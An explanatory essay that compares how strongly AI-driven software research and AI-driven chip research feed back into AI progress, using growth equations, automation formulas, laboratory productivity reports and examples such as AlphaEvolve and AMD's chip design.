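# Software and hardware research feedback loops before full AI automation: which is stronger?

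## What are the software and hardware feedback loops?

Developers make artificial intelligence (AI) more capable by improving its software and by running that software on more and better computer chips. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all the research behind both, but AI systems now do a growing share. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. AI systems also help to design chips. A feedback loop forms when better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI. That research improves algorithms, data and training methods in the software loop, and chip technology in the hardware loop.

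The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The main line of analysis since then, as Chan and colleagues describe it, also starts from the point where AI does all the research. Under partial automation, AI does some research tasks and people must do the rest, so a loop can speed research up but cannot run by itself.

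### A common unit for software and chips

A better training algorithm and a better chip are different kinds of thing, so a comparison needs a common unit. The usual choice is effective compute: physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson split the effective compute in the largest training run (the computation that produces a new AI model) into three factors:

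effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP per dollar measures hardware quality. If software becomes twice as efficient, every operation does the work of two. Twice the FLOP per dollar has the same effect on the total, and so does twice the budget. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and therefore their growth rates add too:

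growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, allows a rough check on the two physical factors. The cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 5-fold. The close match is partly luck, since the chip trend starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020.

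Software progress is much harder to measure. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, effective compute grows roughly fiftyfold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, software accounts for nearly 60% of that growth, spending for about a third, and better chips for only a tenth. At the bottom of Ho's interval, software's share drops to about 30%.

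Those shares reflect what past research and budgets achieved, mostly without AI's help, so they don't rank the loops by strength. A loop's strength is how much faster a factor grows when AI contributes to the research, and a slow-growing factor may respond more than a fast-growing one.

The factors are also less separate than the formula suggests. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the main stage of training, to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. In an example Ho takes from that work, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of what looks like software progress therefore came from larger training runs, and a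 software loop confined to a fixed stock of chips would not get those gains. The size of that share is uncertain because the experiments were small and the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of modern models.

### Round each loop, step by step

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can use copies of its current model to do AI research. The copies propose changes to a training method, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. The laboratory then uses the changes that work in its next training run or in further training of the existing model. The new model is more capable, needs less computation for the same work, or both. If it needs half the computation, the laboratory can run twice as many copies on the same chips in the next round of research, without anyone having to manufacture new hardware.

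The hardware loop has more steps and involves several companies. AI does the thinking work at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits on silicon. Better designs and processes let existing factories make chips that each do more calculation. Once enough of these chips are available, AI developers buy them to train more capable models and run more copies. Some of those copies then work on chip research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call this the chip technology loop in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

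They distinguish the chip technology loop, which improves chips, from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots make more chips by mining materials and building and operating factories. The two overlap somewhat, since an improved process can also get more chips out of the same factory. But they enter the formula for effective compute in different places. Better chips raise FLOP per dollar, while more chips mostly require more dollars. Chip technology is also the natural counterpart to software because both advance through research, whereas building another copy of an existing factory is not research.

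The software and hardware loops draw on the same pool of AI labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) expresses total AI labour as available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI running on it. Better chips therefore increase the labour available for software research, and better software does the same for chip research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model that includes such links between research fields, as well as an economic link in which higher output pays for more research.

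### The research equation

Economists compare the effects of extra research in the two fields using an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*).

Let A be the level of a technology, measured by FLOP per dollar for chips and by the efficiency of the algorithms for software. Then dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. Let E be research input, the total effective effort of people and AI. If doubling E always doubled the rate of progress, we could simply write dA/dt = c·E, where c is a constant for how productive research is in general.

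Doubling research effort usually less than doubles the speed of progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why research differs from ordinary production. A second factory can double output by repeating what the first one does, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of an idea is enough. The exponent λ (lambda) represents this loss from working in parallel. With λ = 0.5, doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by √2, a gain of about 41%.

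Ideas also get harder to find as a technology advances, and the exponent β (beta) measures how fast. The full equation is:

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's growth rate, c · E^λ · A^(−β). Each doubling of A therefore cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^β unless research input rises to make up for it. If β were zero, constant research input would keep the growth rate constant.

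Now suppose that research input grows at a steady percentage rate and that the technology has settled into steady growth as well. The growth rate can stay constant only if the push from E^λ exactly cancels the drag from A^(−β). That requires λ times the growth rate of E to equal β times the growth rate of A. The ratio of the two growth rates is then

r = λ/β

and economists call r the returns to research. It is the number of times the technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. With r = 1, twice the research eventually gives twice the efficiency. With r = 5 it gives five doublings, or 32 times the efficiency. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, so the numbers do not carry over from one paper to another.)

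The words "in the long run" matter a great deal here. Imagine two technologies that both improve by 49% a year, the recent pace for AI chips, and both have λ = 0.5. They differ only in β. One day research input doubles, on top of its usual growth, and stays doubled. Solving the equation gives these results:

| | r = 1 (β = 0.5) | r = 5 (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise in the speed of progress | 41% | 41% |
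| Extra doublings after 1 year | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Extra doublings after 10 years | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Extra doublings in the long run | 1 | 5 |

After a year, the two differ very little. The benefit of a high r comes from gains that keep accumulating for decades, while the immediate effect depends on λ.

The value of r also indicates whether progress will speed up once AI does all the research. If the AI workforce doubles whenever the technology doubles, E grows in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of the technology then takes as long as the last if r = 1, longer if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. In the r = 5 example, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so a first doubling of 12 months leads to doublings of roughly 9, 7 and 5 months. The rate of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, not on r alone. A technology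 with λ = 1 and β = 0.6 has an r of only 1.7 but accelerates as fast as the one in the r = 5 example.

Trammell doubts that the equation holds for very large research inputs. It implies that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress, but no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. This objection is strongest when automation multiplies the research workforce by thousands or millions. The increases are smaller under partial automation, so the standard equation is more likely to hold, though Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked it mainly against growth of a few per cent a year.

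### What "stronger" can mean

People who call one loop stronger than the other may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean the early boost, which is how much faster a technology grows soon after AI takes over some of the work. This depends on how much AI raises research input, on λ, on the tasks that still need people, and on how long a result takes to reach the AI that does the next research. As the table shows, r has little effect on it.

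Or they may mean that the loop can sustain itself, with progress accelerating even if human labour and other outside inputs stop growing. The test is whether r exceeds 1 after full automation. Chips are an outside input to the software loop, so software progress would have to keep accelerating with a roughly constant stock of them.

The remaining sense is reach, the total improvement available before physical limits stop progress. A loop might accelerate strongly but reach those limits soon afterwards. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because of these limits.

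Which loop is stronger can depend on the measure, as it does in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give software the shorter lag and the greater reach, about 12 orders of magnitude against 6 for chip technology. But they think the chip technology loop is more likely to sustain acceleration by itself, at about 65% against 50%. They call these numbers very rough, so the gap of 15 percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference. It is still enough to show that the claim "software is stronger" is incomplete without a measure of strength.

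The common view is that software dominates early. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, focus on software in the near term because AI is improving quickly at AI research and developers can use a better model in that research almost at once, whereas hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also expect software to come first. They argue that AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to automate them, while much chip expertise passes from master to apprentice at other firms and chip experiments require physical equipment. Earlier writers often began with hardware. Ord points out that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the long-running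 improvement in chips.

The arguments for software concern how early each loop starts and how quickly it cycles, so they bear on the early boost. But a loop that starts first and cycles quickly may still add little each time if people do the tasks that limit the pace of research. Some of the contrast in speed also comes from counting factory construction as part of hardware. Factory construction belongs to chip production, and for chip technology alone Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a lag of many months. The common view could therefore be right about the first years of partial automation and wrong about which loop can sustain itself, or wrong about the first and right about the second.

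## How much does partial automation speed up each kind of research?

In either loop, the early boost begins when AI raises research input, the E in the research equation, by taking over some of a field's tasks. How much E rises depends on how many tasks AI takes over and how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest.

### From automated tasks to research input

Suppose people do every task in a research field until AI takes over a share x of them. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−x) times as much human effort. If AI does just enough on its own tasks to match that increase, the whole field's research input also rises to 1/(1−x) times its old level. Automating half the tasks therefore doubles the field's research input, even if AI has no advantage in speed or numbers.

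AI can usually do more than keep pace, because a laboratory can run many copies at once. To estimate what the surplus is worth, Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy uses a standard formula from economics. A simple version is:

E = [x · a^ρ + (1−x) · h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Research input before automation equals 1. After automation, human effort on each remaining task is h = 1/(1−x), and AI effort on each automated task is a. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another, with ρ = 1 meaning completely. If ρ is negative, the tasks complement each other, so extra coding cannot replace a missing decision about which experiment to run.

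Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5. As a grows without limit, a^ρ shrinks to zero and research input approaches

(1/(1−x))^(1 − 1/ρ) = (1/(1−x))^3

The table gives Davidson's minimum and maximum for three values of x, with two cases in between from the same formula.

| Share of tasks AI does (x) | Minimum: AI keeps pace with people | AI effort per task 10 times human effort | AI effort per task 100 times human effort | Maximum: unlimited AI effort |
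|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 17 | 38 | 64 |

The maximum speed-up is 1.6 times the minimum when AI can do x = 20% of the tasks, 4 times at 50% and 16 times at 75%. The gap grows because unlimited AI effort helps only on the tasks that AI can do. At 20%, people still do four-fifths of the tasks, so their work largely determines the speed of research, however much AI adds to the other fifth. At 75%, with abundant AI effort, three-quarters of the tasks no longer limit progress, and the whole human workforce can concentrate on the last quarter.

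The maximum also depends heavily on ρ, whose value Davidson based on evidence he calls only weakly relevant. With half the tasks automated, the maximum falls from 8 to 4 if ρ is −1 and rises to 64 if ρ is −0.2. The minimum doesn't depend on ρ.

These multiples apply to research input, and the speed of progress rises by a smaller multiple if λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, as in the earlier example, an eightfold rise in research input initially makes progress 2.8 times as fast.

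### What AI laboratories have measured

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines it could trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and because some of the other lines came from automatic tools rather than people.

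Setting x at 80% would mean research input rises between 5-fold and 125-fold. That is far too high, because writing code is only part of AI research. If coding used to take up a third of researchers' time, for example, automating 80% of it would put x at about 27% and the minimum increase at 1.4-fold.

Chan and colleagues report a second Anthropic figure that is closer to x in the formula. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At x = 26%, research input rises to between 1.35 and 2.5 times its old level. The figure is still only a rough match for x, because AI completes some work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four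 years. A job like this adds a lot to the total amount of work done but perhaps little to research.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain than one would expect from these numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. In the formula, a fourfold gain requires x to be between 37% and 75%. But AI completed only 1% of the work by itself that month, which would allow a gain of at most 3%.

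Part of the explanation must be that the formula counts only tasks AI takes over, while most of the benefit in early 2026 came from people working closely with AI on tasks they still directed. Overestimation probably explains some of the rest. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites research by the evaluation organisation METR showing that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.

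An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put agent use in the company's research organisation at 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. But a day of agent work is not equivalent to a day of human work. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

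The company reported more recent success rates in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computation a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

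A 46% success rate doesn't mean x is 46% either, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they gave agents half their work and the agents completed 46% of it, x would be 23% and the minimum gain 1.3. Both values are close to those from Anthropic's August figure, but the share of work delegated is only an assumption. The success rates also leave out the time people spend checking failed attempts.

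Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. It could still have been using AI extensively. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research input each year to maintain its pace, and AI may have supplied part of that increase. But the report is evidence against the larger estimates, because a sudden quadrupling of research input should have made progress visibly faster unless something else, such as computing power, was holding it back.

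### From productivity to progress

Estimates differ on how much gains in staff productivity speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast, and estimates that about 5 times as fast would be enough.

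If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood Research's about 0.43. A genuine fourfold gain in speed would then make AI progress about 30% faster on Anthropic's estimate and 80% faster on Redwood Research's. Neither organisation can yet check its estimate against a laboratory where researchers work five or forty times as fast.

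Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether current gains are large enough for the software loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, and multiply three quantities:

returns to research × rise in research input per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

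The calculation multiplies three factors. It uses 1 for the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from each 1% increase in research input, because both roughly tripled each year. It uses 6.5 for the index points gained per unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three factors exceeds 1, which requires each additional index point to raise research input by about 15%.

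The current gain seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold rise. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. And because research uses computing power as well as labour, research input rises by less than staff productivity does.

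The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. Using Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, instead of threefold, would roughly double the estimated returns to research and lower the threshold to about 7%. A true fourfold gain would exceed that threshold, but a twofold gain, at about 4% per point, would not. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger, because recent models have added more to research productivity per point than early ones did. Even a loop that falls short of the threshold can provide an early boost.

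### What AI has done in chip design

Most evidence on chips comes from individual projects, so it is harder to turn into a value of x. In one example from November 2026, OpenAI's models helped the chip designer AMD improve its next flagship graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power use, performance and chip area, according to Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. The work reportedly fitted a year of chip development into less than five months.

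Doing a year's work in five months is a speed-up of 2.4 times. If research input rose by the same factor, the formula gives an x of between 25% and 58% for the project. The low end of that range is close to Anthropic's August figure, so the AMD case doesn't suggest that chip design is far behind. But this is one project that the companies chose to publicise, and the speed-up depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. The 14% gain also may not be entirely a gain in FLOP per dollar. If it were, it would equal about four months of progress at the recent rate of 49% a year.

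AI has a longer record in chip layout, which means deciding where each part of a circuit goes. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system, as an example of AI that already helps with chip design. AlphaChip places the blocks of a circuit one at a time and learns, over many attempts, to produce layouts that score higher. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, known as TPUs. Some chip-design researchers outside the company dispute that it outperforms established layout software. It can arrange the parts of a design but can't decide what the chip should do.

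AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, allows a more direct comparison, because Google applied the same system to training software and to chip circuits. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more proposals. The system can work on any problem for which people can write such a test.

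For training software, AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. The new code ran 23% faster on average, but this cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%, because that code accounted for about a twentieth of training time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites the saving as an early case of AI improving AI research.

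In chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices. Google's engineers checked that the new circuit still gave correct results and included the change in a forthcoming TPU. However, the software that later turns circuit descriptions into physical layouts found the same improvement independently, so AlphaEvolve's change added little to the final chip.

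AlphaEvolve produced usable work in both software and hardware, and both gains were small. The software change was more valuable, but one example from each field isn't enough to show that software is generally easier to improve. Cunningham and colleagues explain why many such gains may run out. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. And if AI improves only some parts of a process, the other parts soon account for most of the resources the process uses.

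### Is software really easier to automate?

Besides AI companies' data on their own workflows, Chan and colleagues give three reasons to expect early automation of AI research: it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give companies a competitive advantage.

Chip design, like software research, is largely digital work that involves writing code, running simulations and optimising numerical scores. The physical obstacles to automating hardware research lie mostly in process technology, the manufacturing side, where engineers develop new materials and new ways to print and etch circuits. FLOP per dollar depends on both chip design and process technology, so today's AI can probably take over a smaller share of tasks in hardware research as a whole than in software research. In his 2023 report, however, Davidson assumed that AI would find tasks in both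 software and hardware research somewhat easier than those in the wider economy.

Tasks done entirely on computers are also not necessarily easy to automate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of one kind of software task but 25% of another, so treating "software" as having a single level of automation could be misleading.

The evidence for quick feedback is stronger. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it has the model speed up code that trains a small AI system, and checks the result with fixed tests for correctness. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't predict the effect on real training runs, but the improvement between models is large.

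AI does less well on tasks without an immediate score. Anthropic asked models what they would have done at 129 points where a researcher had chosen an unproductive next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Choosing research directions therefore remains mostly a human task, and the formula implies that the tasks left to humans matter more as AI takes over the others.

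Some chip research gets faster feedback than some software research. A simulator can score a circuit design within the same automatic loop that AlphaEvolve uses for code, whereas a new model architecture may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in finding more efficient ways to run models. OpenAI's low success rate on code for running models doesn't fit that expectation well, although success on delegated tasks doesn't measure the total benefit to research.

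The AMD project seems to weaken the argument from data. AI companies have the best records of how people do AI research, and chip firms keep their designs and methods secret. But a chip firm can use an AI company's models in its own work, as AMD did, without sharing its data with the whole industry. Knowledge that engineers pass on in person, especially in manufacturing, would still be hard to capture this way.

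The evidence suggests that software is ahead, mostly because AI laboratories can use new models in their own research immediately and have reported broad use of them. There is much less evidence that chip design must wait until AI has automated software research.

### What automation cannot supply

In software research, an AI system that writes code and plans experiments still needs computing power to run them, and a laboratory doesn't gain chips by replacing human labour with AI labour. Anthropic has already found that faster coding made human code review a new bottleneck, and computing power could become the next one.

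Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used the same type of formula as before, with labour and computing power as the two inputs, each with a weight of one half. If labour grows without limit while computing power stays fixed, software progress can speed up by a factor of at most 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 32 at ρ = −0.2, with no maximum at ρ = 0. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

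Davidson thinks AI research most likely falls between −0.2 and 0. Researchers with abundant AI labour could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum below 10 implausible. This is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed, but the economic estimates are no more direct, since they come from industries such as manufacturing and from much smaller changes in the ratio of labour to equipment.

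Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the relationship in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, computing power for research and the price of renting it. They then looked at how the companies changed their mix of labour and computing power as relative prices changed.

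The quantity to estimate is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). If σ exceeds 1, the two are substitutes, and enough AI labour can make up for scarce chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits progress.

In the basic version, the two inputs are labour and raw computing power. The price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of research spending fell. This shift in spending towards the cheaper input suggests that the companies were substituting it for labour, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

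The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Computing power became cheaper, but these models grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The same fall in labour's share of spending now leads to the opposite conclusion, that labour and experiments are complements. Companies spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments as these became more expensive, because they could not easily replace them with labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that cannot replace each other at all.

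We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run is the same every year, even though that number is the input of interest in the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for 2024, in which experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power and final training runs used only 10%. The results would change if the ratio of research to training computing power varied over time, but not if it were constant at a different value.

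Forethought argues against the second version. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This argument has some merit, but the number of research staff also multiplied in those years, and that growth may have hidden a worsening bottleneck. Small experiments can also be misleading, because some innovations show their full benefit only at large scale.

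The exact value of ρ matters less under partial automation than this debate suggests. If AI quadruples the effective labour in software research while computing power stays fixed, with equal weights as in Davidson's example, research input rises 1.8 times at ρ = −0.5, 1.9 times at −0.2 and 2.3 times with Whitfill and Wu's σ of 2.58. In most cases, then, the need for experiments limits a fourfold gain in labour to roughly a twofold gain in research input. The exception is when labour and computing power are near-perfect complements, because research input would then hardly rise at all.

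In practice, software researchers get more computing power over time. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in 2026, partly because they had more chips. Better chips from the hardware loop would also ease the computing limit on software research, but better software doesn't relieve a shortage of laboratory equipment in chip research.

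Chip research needs such equipment, as well as test wafers and people to handle them, and manufacturing takes time. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guesses that hardware research would advance about 100 times as fast if unlimited copies of AI did all the thinking but had no additional equipment. He estimates that output across the whole economy would rise about 6-fold under the same conditions.

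He calls these numbers a wild guess from a few weakly relevant sources, and they depend heavily on the share of hardware research tasks that equipment carries out. At ρ = −0.5, the limit is 100 if that share is 10%, but about 11 if it is 30%. The share must also vary within the field, since a circuit designer depends far less on physical equipment than an engineer developing a new etching process.

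Even the lower of these limits is several times the gain AMD reported. Software's limit is also well above current gains, unless labour and computing power are close to perfect complements. For both kinds of research, the more immediate constraint is probably the large share of tasks that people still do.

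## How long does an improvement take to feed back, and what does it cost?

A research result strengthens a feedback loop only when it reaches the AI that does the next research. Some software changes reach it within hours, while a new way of printing circuits takes more than a decade. The costs also differ, because a laboratory can copy better software onto the chips it already uses, but somebody has to make and buy better chips.

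### From a software change to better AI researchers

Engineers can make a finished model cheaper to run by changing its inference code, the program that produces its answers. After checking that the answers are still as good, they install the new code on the lab's servers, so the same chips can run more AI researchers within days or weeks. Improvements to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful agent, can also be ready within weeks.

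A better pre-training method takes longer to feed back because it doesn't improve existing models. The laboratory has to train a new base model, which takes about three months according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, and three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. Training is only part of the wait, since Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the gap between frontier models at one to two years.

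Forethought also estimated how much retraining would slow the software loop after full automation. Under its central assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the lab must also halve the length of its training runs. This takes one doubling in training efficiency, which the lab uses to train an equally capable model in half the time rather than a better model in the same time. The cycle then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

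Retraining delays progress much more if automation arrives suddenly. In one of Forethought's simulations, AI takes over all software research while training runs still last 100 days. Software efficiency then goes to infinity in 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it, or 10 months if the first training run lasts only 30 days. In reality, efficiency would reach some limit first. Partial automation is closer to the gradual case, because developers have time to shorten their training runs as research speeds up.

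### From a chip design to an installed chip

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides the process into design, fabrication and packaging, after which manufacturers assemble the chips into servers and racks. Nvidia, for example, announced its Rubin chips in June 2024, and TSMC was making the first ones by August 2025. Engineers test early chips like these for errors, and a serious error means correcting the design and making another batch. Each batch spends roughly three to five months in a leading-edge factory.

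Lee (2026) reported in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* that suppliers in June 2026 expected an upswing from the third quarter. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the following quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Large-scale sales therefore began about a year after the first chips and more than two years after the announcement.

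Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a further delay between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips. Problems with the equipment around a chip can also delay its use. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relays an analyst firm's report that problems with a large circuit board had delayed the rack for Nvidia's next chip. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that the company did not address the reported delay.

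Rubin is a new design on an existing manufacturing process, and new processes take longer. TSMC began volume production with its 5-nanometre process in 2020, its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. Rubin uses the 3-nanometre generation, so nearly four years passed between the start of volume production and Nvidia's first large sales of an AI chip made with that generation. Smaller process improvements, such as those that reduce the number of faulty chips, can reach existing factories sooner.

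New lithography equipment, which prints the circuits, takes the longest. ASML delivered its first prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in 2006, and the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Ord cites designing a successor to EUV as an example of a feedback loop that takes decades.

| Improvement | Approximate lag |
|---|---|
| An agent's instructions and tools | Seconds to days |
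| Inference code or post-training | Days to weeks |
| A better base model | 3 months or more |
| A chip design on an existing process | 1 year from first chips to large-scale sales, then most of a year to match the installed stock |
| A new manufacturing process | Several years |
| New lithography equipment | More than a decade |
| A new chip factory (chip production) | 3 to 4 years |

These differences explain why estimates for "hardware" vary so much. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill say "many months" because they start with a finished design and assume that existing factories will make it. They think production can begin within weeks, but that it would take about 12 months to make as many new chips as the world already has. Chan and colleagues say years because they count more hardware as well as better hardware, and making more requires building factories. For example, TSMC's first factory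 in Arizona took from 2021 to late 2024 to build and bring into production.

For the chip technology loop, "many months" is a fair estimate for design improvements, though slightly optimistic given Rubin's history. It is too short for process technology improvements.

### Why the installed stock matters

Better software can run on chips a laboratory already has, but a better chip helps only to the extent that somebody buys it. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on chips and spends another $100 million, evenly over a year, on chips with a new design that provides 40% more computing power per dollar. If the old chips provide 100 units of computing power, the new ones provide 140, for a total of 240 at the end of the year. With the old design, the total would have been 200, so the average gain across all the company's chips is 20%.

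The average gain is 40% multiplied by the share of total spending that went to new chips. The next table compares the new chip with a software improvement that makes every chip 40% more productive, assuming the stock of chips keeps doubling every year.

| Time since the improvement became available | Share of spending on new chips | Average gain from better chips | Gain from better software |
|---|---|---|---|
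| 0 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 6 months | 33% | 13% | 40% |
| 1 year | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 years | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 years | 88% | 35% | 40% |

Over the first year, the software improvement provides three times as much extra computation as the chip improvement, even though both are 40% improvements and the new chips are on sale from the first day.

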